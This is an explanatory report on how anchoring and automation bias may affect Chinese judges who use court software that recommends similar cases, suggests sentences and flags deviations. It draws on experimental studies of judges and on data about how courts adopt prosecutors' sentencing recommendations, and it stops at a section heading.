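# Anchoring and automation bias in judges' use of recommended cases and sentences

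## What the systems show a judge, and the two biases in question

Anchoring occurs when a person's numerical judgment shifts towards a number they saw beforehand, called the anchor. Automation bias occurs when a person gives a machine's output more weight than its reliability warrants instead of checking for themselves. Both are relevant to judges in China, where court software retrieves earlier cases, suggests sentences and flags draft judgments that depart from past practice.

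Chinese courts took on 37.486 million trial and enforcement cases in 2025, 10.8 per cent more than the year before, according to the Supreme People's Court's *最高人民法院工作报告* (2026), its annual work report to the national legislature. Software that saves judges time is obviously appealing at that volume. Yet the court's president, Zhang Jun, warned on the same occasion that relying on algorithms puts judicial fairness at risk, according to Caixin's *Two Sessions* (2026).

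### Why judges must look at earlier cases

The policy behind the software is called "similar judgments for similar cases". *Similar Judgments for Similar Cases* (Du, 2019) explains that it requires a judge to apply the same criteria as in earlier cases from the same court, from the court above, or from elsewhere if they have guiding significance. Fairness to defendants is part of the reason. *量刑自由裁量权的边界* (Wu, 2021) analysed nearly 50,000 Beijing judgments for theft, fraud, robbery, intentional injury and causing traffic accidents, and found that the identity of the judge explained between 5 and 11 per cent of the differences in sentence. Most judges stayed close to their colleagues' collective practice, but a few departed from it markedly, some of them for several offences. Hierarchy also matters. In an exchange on the blog Supreme People's Court Monitor, Yuan Ye, a former court intern, wrote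 that the court's dominant motive is arguably internal administrative consistency, more than any attachment to precedent.

China has no general doctrine of binding precedent, and some court rules once forbade judges to cite past decisions. Xu, in *Rethinking China's Emerging Case Law System*, traces the change to the Guiding Cases, which the Supreme People's Court has selected, edited and published since 2011. There were only 229 by May 2024, and judges rarely cited them. In 2020, the peak year up to then, 2,215 cases, or about one in 13,000, referred to a Guiding Case.

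In July 2020 the court widened the pool with a set of guiding opinions on similar-case search, meaning a search for earlier comparable judgments that the judge carries out. Library of Congress' *China* (2020) sets out the terms. A judge must search if the case is going to a meeting of specialised judges or to the adjudication committee, a court's senior deciding body; if the relevant rule is unclear or courts have not settled on one; if a court president or division head asks for a search; or in "other relevant circumstances". An earlier case counts as similar if its basic facts, its points of dispute or its legal questions resemble those of the case at hand. The search runs down a ranking:

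1. Guiding Cases of the Supreme People's Court
2. that court's typical cases and its other judgments
3. reference cases and judgments of the province's high court
4. judgments of the next court up and of the judge's own court

A judge who finds a match at one level need not search the lower levels. Below the level of Guiding Cases, judges should prefer judgments from the past three years. They should follow a matching Guiding Case unless it conflicts with a later law or judicial interpretation, and may consider matches from other levels.

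An ordinary theft case can be exempt from the search requirement. Wang and Sun (2020), in *对最高人民法院《关于统一法律适用加强类案检索的指导意见（试行）》的解读*, read the opinions as letting courts skip the search in routine cases with little in dispute. According to Xu, however, the open-ended last category and the breadth of internal supervision quickly made searching an integral part of judicial work. Since May 2024, a judge who does search must also consult the People's Court Case Database, a collection of edited cases approved by the Supreme People's Court. It held 4,338 cases when the Supreme People's Court Monitor described it. A reference case from the database still cannot serve as the legal basis of a judgment, according to Supreme People's Court Monitor's *Update on the People’s Court Case Database* (2024).

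Departing from an earlier case can also take more work than following it. Under 2021 measures quoted in Yuan Ye's *How “Case Law” Works in the Chinese Courts*, a panel should suggest sending its draft judgment to a meeting of professional judges if the draft conflicts with a Guiding Case or with the Supreme People's Court's own judgments in similar cases. A judge may therefore follow an earlier case simply to avoid the meeting, without being influenced by either bias.

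### One theft case on the screen

Suppose a defendant steals goods worth 8,000 yuan, confesses and pays the money back. Such a case can trigger displays from several systems, and a judge in any one court may see only some of them.

Software first extracts the relevant facts from the electronic file. The Hainan High People's Court introduced a system that does this automatically and then drafts a judgment from data on past decisions, as Yuan Shenggao reported in *AI-assisted sentencing speeds up cases in judicial system* (2019). In theft cases the most important fact is the amount, which Peng places at the centre of current sentencing in *量刑指导意见的司法实践与重构*. If the program misreads 8,000 yuan as 80,000, every later display will repeat the mistake. The extraction can happen before the judge has opened the file or formed a view of the case.

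The prosecutor may well have an AI system. Wu and Lin (2026), in *When Algorithms Meet Justice*, describe a prosecutor in Shanghai who reviews a theft case with a system that recommends similar cases, suggests whether to detain the suspect and predicts the likely sentence. If the prosecutor proposed that sentence to the court, the judge would receive the system's prediction under the prosecutor's name.

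The systems also show judges earlier cases through similar-case push, in which software selects judgments and displays them without being asked. The Shanghai High People's Court's *上海“数字法院”（二期）-数助办案子系统建设项目采购需求* gives the most detailed account of how this is meant to work. It is a specification for software that the court wants built, so it is evidence of design more than of use. The program is to break the pending case into elements, compare these with the guiding and reference cases in the national database, and score each candidate. Cases scoring below 70 are not shown, and those that match on all three of facts, claims and points of dispute go to the top. The judge can open the full text of a case with the matching passages highlighted, or view its details beside those of the pending case. The score measures how similar the cases are, not whether the earlier sentence was right. The highlighting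 marks only what the two cases share, so the judge has to notice differences such as an old conviction.

The list can appear before or after the judge has read the full file, so whether the judge already has a view depends on working habits. A manual search at least requires someone to frame the question first, although according to Yuan Ye, that person is usually the judge's assistant or an intern.

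The software may then suggest a sentence, which it can reach in two ways. One is to calculate it from the sentencing guidelines, by setting a baseline term and adjusting it for the circumstances. The Shanghai specification provides for this in three offences (obstructing officials, dangerous driving and assaulting police). For obstructing officials and assaulting police, it mentions reductions of 10 to 60 per cent for circumstances such as youth or voluntary surrender. Theft is not one of the three, but the calculation would be much the same. With an invented baseline of 12 months and a total reduction of 30 per cent for the confession and the repayment, the result is 12 × 0.7 = 8.4 months. The screen might show that figure or a range around it, such as seven to ten months.

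The other route is to predict the sentence statistically. *人工智能辅助法官决策研究* did this for each case using 460,486 records from the national judgments website and a neural network suited to sequences such as text. Unlike the arithmetic, which gives the sentence the guidelines imply for the facts as entered, the network gives the sentence courts have tended to impose, including any flaws in that practice. For this reason, Wang (2025) objects in *论人工智能时代量刑规范化的实体进路* that a precise prediction need not be a just sentence. Here too the judge may still be undecided when the figure appears. If the program also supplies a draft judgment, it could put a sentence in writing before the judge does.

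If the judge puts 18 months in the draft, the system may issue a deviation warning, an alert that a draft judgment or sentence lies outside the range the system computes from past cases. The Diplomat (2019) reported that some courts had tried to develop one under the name "abnormal judgment warning". The statistical model that predicts sentences can also produce these warnings, by measuring how far the actual sentence lies from the predicted one and flagging the outliers. A second Shanghai specification, the Shanghai High People's Court's *上海“数字法院”（二期）－数助监督子系统建设项目采购需求*, covers many kinds of alert and sets completion for the end of 2026. Some are to go off when the judge finalises the text of the judgment. The prompt is "silent" or "forced", depending on the risk. One planned group checks the consistency of fines in theft and several other offences, so the fine in the example might set off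 an alert even if the prison term did not.

By this stage the judge has already written down a view, and the alert prompts the judge to reconsider it. The alert is also part of a system of supervision. The judge can mark an alert as helpful or unhelpful, or record having checked and corrected the draft, and the court plans to compile figures on how each court responds.

### A case, a number, a range and a warning

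These displays may affect a judge in different ways, so evidence about one may not apply to another. An earlier case comes with facts and reasons, so a judge can test the comparison and reject it. But the sentence imposed in that case might still anchor a judge who finds its reasoning irrelevant. A judge can't test a bare figure of 8.4 months in the same way unless the program shows how it reached that figure.

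A range leaves judges a choice but may narrow it if they treat the ends as limits or start from whichever end they read first. It can also leave out unusual past sentences. Cai, in *量刑信息系统建构的域外经验与中国方案*, describes sentencing information systems in Canada, Australia, Japan and elsewhere that show judges the distribution of past sentences in comparable cases and the factors that affected them. A judge who sees the whole distribution can see, for example, that an 18-month sentence is rare but has been imposed, which a range of "seven to ten months" would not show.

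A warning does not have to include a number. It reaches the judge after they have decided, so it cannot shape their first impression. It may prompt the judge to reread the file and find a real mistake, or it may lead the judge to expect questions from a superior and reduce the sentence without rereading anything. The final judgment could look the same either way.

### When following is a bias and when it is good sense

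Researchers often measure anchoring with the anchoring index, which is the difference between the judgments people make after a high and a low anchor, divided by the difference between the two anchors. If one group of judges sees a suggested sentence of 6 months and gives 9 months on average, while another group sees 18 months for the same case and gives 15, the index is (15 − 9) / (18 − 6) = 0.5. An index of 0 would mean that the suggestion made no difference, and 1 would mean that the judgments moved by the full distance between the anchors. The index measures the size of the shift but not its cause, for which psychologists have several explanations.

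Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. A commission error is following a machine's wrong advice despite contrary evidence. For example, a program misreads 8,000 yuan as 80,000, and the judge adopts the inflated sentence even though the correct amount is in the file. An omission error is missing a problem because the machine did not flag it. The Shanghai court has ordered an alert for judgments that overlook a defendant's status as a repeat offender. A judge who relies on that alert may stop checking criminal records and so miss a repeat offender whose record never reached the system.

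Anchoring requires a number, which can come from a person, such as a prosecutor demanding a particular sentence. Automation bias requires a machine, but the output need not be a number, since a judge can also be misled by a badly matched case or an alert system that gives no warning. Both biases can occur when software displays a recommended sentence. An experimenter can begin to separate them by showing judges the same figure, attributed once to a colleague and once to a program. If the figure influenced judges more when attributed to the program, that would suggest the machine had an effect of its own, though not necessarily an excessive one.

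Neither effect is the same as learning from a good source. China Justice Observer's *Similar Case Retrieving* (2021) defends the search duty by arguing that higher courts are more likely to be right, so their judgments are good models for the courts below. This argument is reasonable for cases that experienced judges have decided and the Supreme People's Court has reviewed, but weaker for a predicted average over hundreds of thousands of judgments. Averaging smooths out the quirks of individual judges, the 5 to 11 per cent that Wu measured, but does not remove an error that most judges share.

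Under simplifying assumptions, a formula gives the weight a judge should put on a program's suggestion. Suppose the judge's own estimate and the program's are both right on average, with independent errors whose variances are J for the judge and P for the program. The most accurate combination then gives the program's figure a weight of J / (J + P). A judge who would have said 12 months and sees a suggestion of 8 should settle on 10 if the two are equally reliable, and on 9 if the judge's variance is three times the program's. When the two are equally reliable, a careful judge would therefore move halfway to the suggestion, even though an experimenter would record that as a sizeable shift. The formula is hard to apply because nobody can look up the correct sentence for a theft and count the errors. "Right on average" also assumes that past practice was sound, and the meaning of consistency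 depends on whether it was. Judges may also know little about how often a program fails. AI Justice Atlas' *China*, an Oxford survey of AI tools in criminal justice, reports that training in them is neither mandatory nor systematic.

Following a suggestion does not show that a judge is biased. The judge might have reached eight months unaided, or might have checked the suggestion against the file and found it sound. The law may also have required the judge to follow it, if the system recommended a Guiding Case. An override, a decision that departs from the system's recommendation, does not prove independence either, because a judge can reject the suggested figure and still choose one closer to it than they would have chosen from the file alone. To show bias, a researcher needs to know what the judge would have done without the display, and needs some reason to think that the display deserved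 less weight than the judge gave it. The cleanest way to establish both is to give judges the same file with different numbers attached, chosen without regard to the case.

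## How a suggested number shifts a sentence

In 2001 the German psychologists Birte Englich and Thomas Mussweiler published experiments of this kind. Trial judges read a file on a rape charge, with witness statements, expert opinions and the relevant passages of the penal code, and then considered a prosecutor's demand of either 34 or 12 months in prison. Judges who considered the higher demand gave sentences almost 8 months longer, according to Mussweiler, Englich and Strack in *Anchoring effect*. The judges averaged more than 15 years of experience, and they knew that a computer science student with no legal expertise was playing the prosecutor. The dem <br>and shifted the sentences of inexperienced law students by about as much.

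Some samples in this early work were very small. One of the 2001 experiments used 19 young trial judges who averaged about nine months on the bench, according to the teaching site InThinking. Englich reports in *Blind or Biased?* (2006) that experienced judges who read the rape file gave anything from an acquittal to five and a half years, and that a shoplifting file produced anything from an acquittal to 15 months. A suggested number can shift a sentence more when the right answer is this uncertain. Chinese guidelines for an ordinary theft may well allow a narrower range, in which case the same influence would move a sentence by fewer months.

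### Demands made by chance

A judge could defend moving somewhat towards a prosecutor's demand, even one made by a student, by saying that the figure might reflect something about the case. In *Playing dice with criminal sentences* (2006), Englich, Mussweiler and Strack therefore used numbers that were progressively harder to defend. In one experiment, judges and prosecutors imagined that a journalist had phoned to ask whether the sentence in the rape case would be higher or lower than one year. For another group, the figure was three years. Sentences averaged about 25 months after the lower figure and 33 months after the higher one.

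In another experiment, researchers clearly told participants that the prosecutor's demand they saw was a random number and reflected no expertise. The participants were judges and prosecutors with an average of 13 years' experience, recruited at a training conference. They read about a woman who had stolen from a supermarket for the twelfth time, then saw a demand of either three or nine months on probation. Each participant marked the demand as too low, too high or just right, and then passed sentence. Those who saw the nine-month demand gave higher sentences.

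Some of them might not have believed the statement. So in the dice experiment the participants threw dice themselves and wrote the total into the questionnaire as the prosecutor's demand. The researchers had loaded the dice to give three or nine. Most participants (79 per cent) said the number was irrelevant to their decision, but those who threw a nine still gave longer sentences than those who threw a three.

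By Englich's own account, the participants who threw dice were junior lawyers with some early courtroom experience, and they were given the shoplifting case. The experiment is often retold as a study of judges. Even *Can Judges Make Reliable Numeric Judgments?* (Rachlinski, Wistrich and Guthrie, 2015) describes judges who throw dice and then sentence a robber. The evidence on experienced judges and random numbers comes from the version without dice, where judges had to take the experimenter's word that the number was random.

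### From months to a weight

The anchoring index, the gap between the average sentences divided by the gap between the anchors, puts these results on a common scale. For the dice experiment, The Decision Lab's *Does Anchoring Work In The Courtroom?* charts average sentences of about 5 after a three and about 8 after a nine (its labels give years, but the lawyers sentenced in months). The index is then

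(8 − 5) / (9 − 3) = 0.5.

Because both averages are rounded, the true value could be anywhere between about 0.33 and 0.67. The student prosecutor's demands give an index of about 8 / 22, or 0.36, and the journalist's question gives 8 / 24, or 0.33. In the 1974 experiment that made anchoring famous, people watched a wheel of fortune stop at 10 or 65, then estimated what percentage of the United Nations' member countries were African. Their average answers were 25 and 45 per cent, an index of 0.36.

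A simple model shows what the index measures. Suppose a judge's final sentence s is a blend of the figure m that the judge would have reached alone and the displayed figure d:

s = (1 − w)m + wd

Here w is the weight the judge gives to the display. At w = 0 the judge ignores it, and at w = 1 the judge copies it. Now let one group of judges see a high figure H and another a low figure L. If the experimenter assigns judges to the groups at random, the average m will be the same in both, apart from chance. The average sentences are then

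(1 − w)m + wH in the high group, and

(1 − w)m + wL in the low group.

Subtracting the second from the first removes m and leaves w(H − L). The index divides this by H − L, which leaves w, the weight judges give the displayed figure. Researchers use two anchors because this lets them estimate w without knowing what any judge would have decided alone. The method assumes that judges give the same weight to a high figure as to a low one, which may not hold if one of the figures is absurd.

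The model can also be used to estimate m, the sentence the lawyers would have given without any dice. If w = 0.5 and the average sentence after a nine is 8 months, then 8 = 0.5m + 4.5, so m is about 7 months. These figures are rounded, and the experiment had no group without a number to check the estimate against.

Because w is an average over people, an index of 0.5 could describe a court where every judge moves halfway to the displayed figure, or one where half the judges copy it and the rest ignore it. Any shared weight also brings sentences closer together. If two judges would have chosen 6 and 16 months, and both give a weight of 0.5 to the same displayed figure, their sentences will be 5 months apart instead of 10. A court that measured only the spread of its sentences would therefore record an improvement even if the figure came from dice.

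### Caps, motions and the order of cases

In the German experiments, the number was always a possible sentence. American researchers have found similar effects from numbers that nobody proposed as an answer. The first of these experiments appeared in *Inside the Judicial Mind* (2001), Guthrie, Rachlinski and Wistrich's study of 167 federal magistrate judges, according to an extract on the legal news site Above the Law. The judges had to set damages for a person badly injured by a delivery truck. Half of them first ruled on a motion to dismiss the case because it was worth less than $75,000, the minimum for a federal court. The motion had no merit, and nearly all of them denied it. Yet this group awarded $882,000 on average, compared with $1,249,000 among judges who had seen no motion.

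One group saw no number, so its average estimates m directly. Rearranging the model gives w = (m − s) / (m − d). With amounts in thousands of dollars, w = (1,249 − 882) / (1,249 − 75) = 0.31, which is close to the German figures. Rachlinski and colleagues concede, though, that a judge could have taken the motion as a sign that the defendant honestly thought the claim was small.

Their 2015 experiments, with more than 600 trial judges in three countries, were designed to rule out this kind of excuse. Canada's Supreme Court has capped damages for pain and suffering, and trial judges know about the cap. The researchers gave 115 Canadian judges a case worth far less than the cap and told half of them the cap's exact current amount, which was $332,236 in the first year of the study. The median award was $85,000 among the judges who were told the amount and $57,500 among the others. Most of that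 difference came from the version in which the defendant mentioned the cap, where the median rose from $45,000 to $100,000. When the mention wasn't attributed to anyone, the median rose only from $55,000 to $60,000. A defendant who brings up the maximum may seem worried about having to pay it, so the judges may have inferred that the injury was serious. But the effect also appeared among 65 newly elected judges in New York, where neither side used the cap as an argument. Those who were asked to suppose that a cap of $750,000 applied gave a median award of $250,000, compared with $100,000 for the others.

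Even the unit of measurement affected sentences when no one had suggested a figure. The researchers asked 135 judges to sentence a man who had stabbed another customer to death in a bar. The half who had to answer in years gave an average of 9.7 years, while the half who had to answer in months gave an average of 66.4 months, or about five and a half years. The researchers suspect that judges get used to the unit their own jurisdiction uses, so the gap would probably shrink in daily work. Still, changing the unit on a court's sentencing screen may affect sentences.

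An earlier sentence can serve as the anchor for the next one. Newly appointed military judges sentenced two unrelated defendants, one for threatening a colleague with an unloaded pistol and one for manslaughter. They gave 1.15 years for the threat when it came first and 1.61 when it followed the manslaughter. They gave 8.52 years for the manslaughter when it came first and 6.65 when it followed the threat. Judges in Arizona and the Netherlands, for whom the lesser crime was a battery, also punished it more severely after dealing with the manslaughter, but their manslaughter sentences barely depended on the order.

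Srinivasan (2023), in *Judicial Scarring*, found a similar effect in real courtrooms. Judges in Cook County, Illinois, gave sentences an estimated 13 per cent longer after they had sentenced someone for first-degree murder. The increase was twice as large for defendants who resembled the murderer in race and in the severity of the charge. Anchoring on the previous sentence would not by itself explain a larger increase for defendants of the same race, so the murder case probably affected how judges saw later defendants as well as the scale they used for sentences.

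In the last of the 2015 experiments, 242 judges in Ohio set damages for a teacher who had lost an arm. In two versions of the case, the teacher mentioned that someone on a "court television show" had won either $150,000 or $10 million. A third version mentioned no amount. The judges were told that they had ruled the remark irrelevant. Median awards were $500,000 after the low figure, $750,000 with no figure and $1 million after the high one. The evidence was stronger for the low figure's effect, because the high figure made no significant difference in a test suited to data with a few enormous awards. Half the judges also read about three awards in other injury cases, ranging from $214,000 for a thumb to $11 million for paralysis and brain damage. The researchers hoped these awards would steady the judges' sense of scale. Among judges given no television figure, reading about them raised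 the median from $750,000 to $1 million. Figures from other cases can therefore shift an award even when they are meant to inform the judge.

The most extreme anchor so far is a street address. Rachlinski and Wistrich (2026), in *Anchoring's Absurd Influence on Judging*, tested this anchor on 563 judges and found that it influenced them. In a version they described on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, 526 judges fined a music venue for breaking a noise ordinance. The venue was named after its address, and half of the judges knew it as "Roadhouse 58" and half as "Roadhouse 11,866". Nobody in the case demanded or proposed the number as a fine, and the address is irrelevant to how large the fine should be.

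### Three explanations, and how they have fared

The oldest explanation is insufficient adjustment, in which people start at the anchor and move towards a plausible answer, stopping as soon as they reach one. Suppose a lawyer would accept anything from four to seven months for the shoplifter. The lawyer would come down to seven if the starting point were nine, and go up to only four if it were three. Mussweiler and colleagues point out a difficulty with this explanation, which is that plausible anchors also work. A judge who finds 34 months acceptable has no reason to adjust and should stay there.

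On this account, adjustment takes effort and proceeds in steps, so people in a hurry should also stop sooner and end up closer to the anchor. *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model* (Röseler, Incerti and colleagues, 2025) tested this in four preregistered studies with 898 participants. In one, 180 people estimated the lengths of rivers after seeing a hint that was either double or half the true length. Some had two minutes for a list of 30 rivers, and others had as long as they liked. The analysis used only the first six rivers, which everyone had time to reach. The hints had a very large effect, moving estimates by an average of 1,567 kilometres, but people with a time limit were not significantly more affected. The other three studies found no effect of time either.

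A weakness of the river study is that its time limit barely changed people's pace. Those with the limit spent about half as long on the task, but most of them finished only 12 to 17 of the 30 rivers, and they reported feeling hardly any more hurried than the rest. The researchers also acknowledge that adjustment might happen within milliseconds, too quickly for such limits to interrupt. They reject the present version of the model but still think a better version is the most promising way forward. In court, giving a judge more time with the file may not be enough to weaken an anchor.

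Another account, which psychologists call selective accessibility, holds that the anchor changes which facts come to mind. A judge considering whether nine months is right looks for reasons why it might be and thinks of the twelve thefts, while a judge considering three months thinks of how little the goods were worth. Those facts are still the easiest to recall when the judge chooses a sentence. *Playing dice with criminal sentences* supports this account with a fourth study, in which incriminating arguments came to mind more readily after a high demand. Harris and colleagues (2019) have since published failures to replicate one of the general theory's key results, and Röseler and colleagues regard the theory as falsified. But in a review, *Anchoring Effect in Legal Decision-Making* (2021), Bystranowski, Janik and colleagues judged that the evidence did not decide between selective accessibility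 and its main rival.

Under the rival theory, scale distortion, the anchor changes how large a number seems to the judge but not how the judge sees the case. Shane Frederick and Daniel Mochon found that people who first estimated a raccoon's weight gave lower estimates of a giraffe's weight in pounds. The raccoon question did not affect estimates of the giraffe's height, or of how many grand pianos would balance it. People apparently still pictured an animal of the same size, but a thousand pounds had come to seem like more. Similarly, if a judge has just sentenced someone to one year, eight years may seem much longer than it otherwise would, even if the judge thinks no better of the second defendant.

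Rachlinski and colleagues favour this account. It fits the gap between months and years well, because a unit of time contains no facts that could prompt selective recall. The studies of time pressure offer some indirect support. Röseler and colleagues found that anchoring weakened or disappeared in the two studies where people answered on a visual scale or chose between two options instead of writing their own number. This is roughly what we would expect if the distortion occurs when people turn an impression into a number, although those two studies differed from the others in several ways.

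Evidence from civil cases supports both explanations, some of it from a single experiment. In mock trials by Gretchen Chapman and Brian Bornstein in 1996, people awarded more when the plaintiff asked for more. According to Bystranowski and colleagues, they did not rate the harm as more severe, which suggests that the request changed only how they used the dollar scale. But according to Englich, they also thought the defendant was more likely to have caused the injury, which a distorted dollar scale should not affect. Quite possibly both effects occur, to different degrees in different tasks.

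The difference between the accounts matters for software. If a displayed sentence changes which facts the judge thinks about, it could also affect the written reasons, and perhaps the choice between prison and probation. The judgment would then contain a coherent set of facts supporting the sentence, with no sign that the judge saw the number first. If the displayed sentence only distorts the scale, the judge's reasons should be much the same whatever number is displayed, and two judgments with identical reasons could end in different sentences. No courtroom experiment described here has compared the reasons judges write after high and low anchors.

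### Two demands in the same case

Most of these experiments gave the judge a single number, but a criminal court usually hears at least two. Englich and colleagues had argued that the defence is at a disadvantage because the prosecutor names a figure first. Imhoff and Nickolaus (2021), in *Combined Anchoring*, tested this with 475 German law students, who read a file about a man who had killed his partner's lover with a bottle. The file contained police, medical and witness reports as well as both closing speeches. German law allows a wide range of sentences for manslaughter, so the researchers could vary the demands a good deal without making them absurd:

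| Prosecution demand | Defence demand | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|
| 105 months | 75 months | 90 months |
| 153 months | 75 months | 114 months |
| 153 months | 27 months | 90 months |

Half the students read the prosecution's demand first, and half read the defence's first. If the first number dominated, students who read the prosecution's demand first would give equally high sentences in the second and third rows, where the prosecution asked for 153 months. If the last number dominated, those who read it last would do so. If both demands counted equally, sentences would follow the average in the right-hand column, whatever the order. Both demands influenced the students, and the order made no difference.

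With two displayed figures, the weighting model becomes s = (1 − w₁ − w₂)m + w₁d₁ + w₂d₂. Neither weight depended on which demand came first. More surprisingly, the individual answers best fitted the idea that some students followed the prosecution and others the defence. If each student had averaged the two demands, the mean sentence would have been the same, but the individual sentences would have been closer together. The pattern of answers is direct evidence that a moderate weight for a group can hide strong reliance by some of its members.

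The students also had a freer task than the German judges. Nobody asked them whether a demand was too high or too low, and they could turn back to any page, which makes the study closer to real work. The study does not rule out order effects in other settings. *Judicial Decision-Making* (Engel, 2022), a survey of experiments, cites evidence that the last assessment a decision-maker hears has the strongest effect on the final judgment.

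It also does not show that the defence is on an equal footing in court, because the two sides' demands are not independent there. Englich reports that defence lawyers shift their recommendations towards the prosecutor's without noticing. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a judge gives each side's demand a weight of 0.3, and that the defence lawyer's figure rises by 0.4 months for every month the prosecutor adds. An extra month in the prosecutor's demand then adds 0.3 months to the sentence directly and 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12 months through the defence, or 0.42 in all. Software could multiply an error in the same way if the prosecutor, the defence lawyer and the judge all consult figures from similar systems, because their three opinions would be less independent than they looked.

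### The pooled estimates

Bystranowski and colleagues combined 29 studies of legal decisions, with 8,549 participants. They expressed the results as d, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation (the spread) of individual judgments. In studies that compared people who saw an anchor with a control group who saw none, d was 0.58 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.44 to 0.73). In studies that compared a high anchor with a low one and had no control group, d was 0.91. The second figure is larger because it adds the upward shift from one anchor to the downward shift from the other. If judgments follow a bell curve, a d of 0.58 means that the average person who saw a high anchor gives a higher figure than about 72 per cent of people who saw none.

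In the weighting model, d equals w(H − L) divided by (1 − w) times the spread of the judges' own figures, so a d of 0.58 does not mean a weight of 0.58. If the judges' own figures have a standard deviation of 4 months and every judge gives the display a weight of 0.25, anchors 6 months apart move the average by 1.5 months and leave a standard deviation of 3 months, which makes d 0.5. With anchors 12 months apart, d is 1 for the same judges, because the experimenter has chosen more extreme numbers and not because the judges are more suggestible. Predicting what a display would do in a given court therefore requires knowing the weight.

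The review found some signs of publication bias, the tendency of studies that find no effect to stay unpublished, which would make the pooled effect too large. A later and much bigger meta-analysis, *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, covered 2,601 effects from all fields, of which 1,280 compared a high anchor with a low one. The average effect for those comparisons was 0.825, on a scale very similar to d. The meta-analysis found extensive publication bias, but the effect remained large after correcting for it. Almost 94 per cent of the variation between results reflected real differences between studies rather than chance, so the average is a poor guide to the effect of any one kind of number.

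*Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects* reports that random numbers, and numbers people merely happen to come across, have reduced effects or none. The dice and street-address results therefore look less typical than their fame suggests, which makes replication more pressing. Imhoff and Nickolaus note that other laboratories have repeated anchoring experiments on general-knowledge questions and found effects two to three times the original size. No direct replication of the dice study seems to have appeared in the 20 years since its publication. The street-address experiment is the closest to one and had hundreds of judges, but they were setting a fine and were not asked to consider the number.

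It is still unclear whether expertise reduces anchoring. Englich found experienced judges just as susceptible as junior lawyers and much more certain of their answers. Rachlinski and colleagues interpret the wider literature as showing that experience reduces anchoring but doesn't eliminate it. Bystranowski and colleagues found preliminary evidence that both legal expertise and the relevance of the anchor make a difference. These findings could be reconciled if knowledge helps when a person can use it to work out what the answer should be. Long experience of criminal cases may not make that possible for a file on which experienced colleagues' decisions range from an acquittal to a sentence of five and a half years.

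### From random numbers to informative ones

Experimenters like random numbers because a throw of the dice should get a weight of zero, so any movement towards it is an error. A prosecutor's recommendation, or a sentence computed from thousands of past cases, may deserve considerable weight. On the previous section's assumptions, the right weight for a program's figure is 0.5 when judge and program are equally reliable. An index of 0.5, which would be an error with dice, would then be correct, and an index of 0.36 would mean that judges were giving the program's figure too little weight. Bias is the gap between the weight judges give a number and the weight it should get, and the experiments measure only the weight judges give.

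How the two kinds of influence combine is less clear. A judge may give an informative number the weight it deserves and then move further towards it, for the same reasons that people move towards a number rolled on dice. In that case, the results with random numbers would estimate the excess influence. Alternatively, people may have a generally useful habit of treating numbers as informative, and apply it even to random ones. The excess would then shrink as the number became more reliable, and might disappear. An experimenter could distinguish these possibilities by showing judges figures of known and varying accuracy and checking whether the weight they gave each figure matched its accuracy. The courtroom studies have mostly compared high numbers with low ones from a single source.

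How a number is presented may matter as much as its accuracy. In nearly all the German experiments, participants first had to say whether the anchor was too high or too low. Imhoff and Nickolaus point out that the effect can vanish without this step, as it did in one of Englich's studies from 2005. However, Imhoff and Nickolaus's students responded to both demands without being asked that question. A deviation warning makes the judge consider whether the draft sentence is too far from the computed range, while a suggested sentence in the corner of a screen requires no comparison. On this evidence, a warning could be the stronger anchor, even though it appears only after the judge has settled on a figure. None of the experiments tested a number that came so late.

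Judges may also respond differently to a questionnaire than they would at a trial. A judge filling in a form at a conference has a page or two of facts, no defendant in the room and no appeal to worry about, and may rely on whatever cue is available. A study of videotaped deliberations by real American juries suggested that real jurors react less favourably to plaintiffs' demands than mock jurors do. Observational studies mostly find that real sentences follow the recommendations, but prosecutors and probation officers ask for harsher sentences when the crime is worse, so the two would move together even if the recommendations had no influence. The same problem affects evidence on prosecutors' recommendations in real Chinese cases.

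Errors in recommended sentences help isolate the effect of the number itself, because the mistaken part contains no information about the crime. Rachlinski and colleagues describe a study of trial judges in Maryland, where officials had filled in some sentencing forms incorrectly, so that the forms recommended the wrong sentence. The errors influenced the sentences that judges imposed. These judges were sentencing real defendants and had good reason to trust the forms. A Chinese judge whose software misread 8,000 yuan as 80,000 would be in much the same position.

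## What real judgments show about recommended sentences

Chinese judges already see a sentence recommended by the prosecutor in most criminal cases. Under the plea leniency system, which the legislature added to the Criminal Procedure Law in 2018, a suspect who admits the crime and accepts punishment can receive a lighter sentence. The prosecutor must then recommend a sentence to the court, including any additional penalty and whether to grant probation. The system covered 88.2 per cent of cases at the trial stage, according to the latest count in *Abolishing the Clause Requiring “Generally Adopt” Sentencing Recommendations by People's Procuratorates* (Sun, 2024). These cases are the closest large body of evidence on what Chinese judges do after seeing a recommended sentence.

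### A recommendation that courts should generally adopt

Under Article 201 of the 2018 law, courts should generally adopt the prosecutor's charge and recommended sentence. Sun lists five exceptions: the conduct was not a crime or calls for no criminal liability, the defendant pleaded guilty unwillingly, the defendant denies the facts, the court finds a different offence from the one charged, or something else might prevent a fair trial.

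A judge who merely finds the sentence wrong has less freedom. The judge can depart from the recommendation only if it is "obviously improper", and joint guidance from 2019 requires the court to notify the prosecutor first, who may revise it. The court sets its own sentence only if the prosecutor refuses or the revised figure is still obviously improper. In 2021 the Supreme People's Procuratorate, which heads the prosecution service, told prosecutors to generally challenge any judgment where the court had skipped this step. The Supreme People's Court disagreed in its commentary on a casino case, saying that a judge who has heard both sides on the sentence at trial may decide directly.

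Scholars disagree too. Yan Zhaohua (2020) argues in *“一般应当采纳”条款适用中的“检”“法”冲突及其化解* that courts should depart from a recommendation only if the case does not meet the basic conditions for plea leniency or the prosecutor's position is obviously improper. Sun wants the legislature to repeal the clause. The legislature planned to begin deliberating an amendment to the law in 2026, according to NPC Observer's *Criminal Procedure Law of the People’s Republic of China*.

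Most prosecutors now make determinate recommendations, which propose one exact sentence instead of a range. In 2023, 97.2 per cent of recommendations were determinate, and courts adopted 97.5 per cent of recommendations in plea leniency cases. An exact sentence is harder to match than a range, yet adoption did not fall as recommendations became more exact. *認罪認罰案件檢察機關量刑建議精准化之路徑探要* (Xu Quanzhi, 2024) cites official figures showing that courts adopted over 95 per cent of recommendations in 2022, when over 90 per cent were determinate. In the first quarter of 2023, courts adopted 97 per cent of recommendations, and 95 per cent were determinate.

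Judges elsewhere follow prosecutors much less often. Sun cites 130 American federal cases from 2015 to 2019 in which doctors took plea deals and were convicted of illegally selling opioids. The judges adopted the prosecutor's recommendation in 42 of them. Seeing a prosecutor's number is evidently not enough by itself to produce 97 per cent agreement.

### 520 sentences in one city

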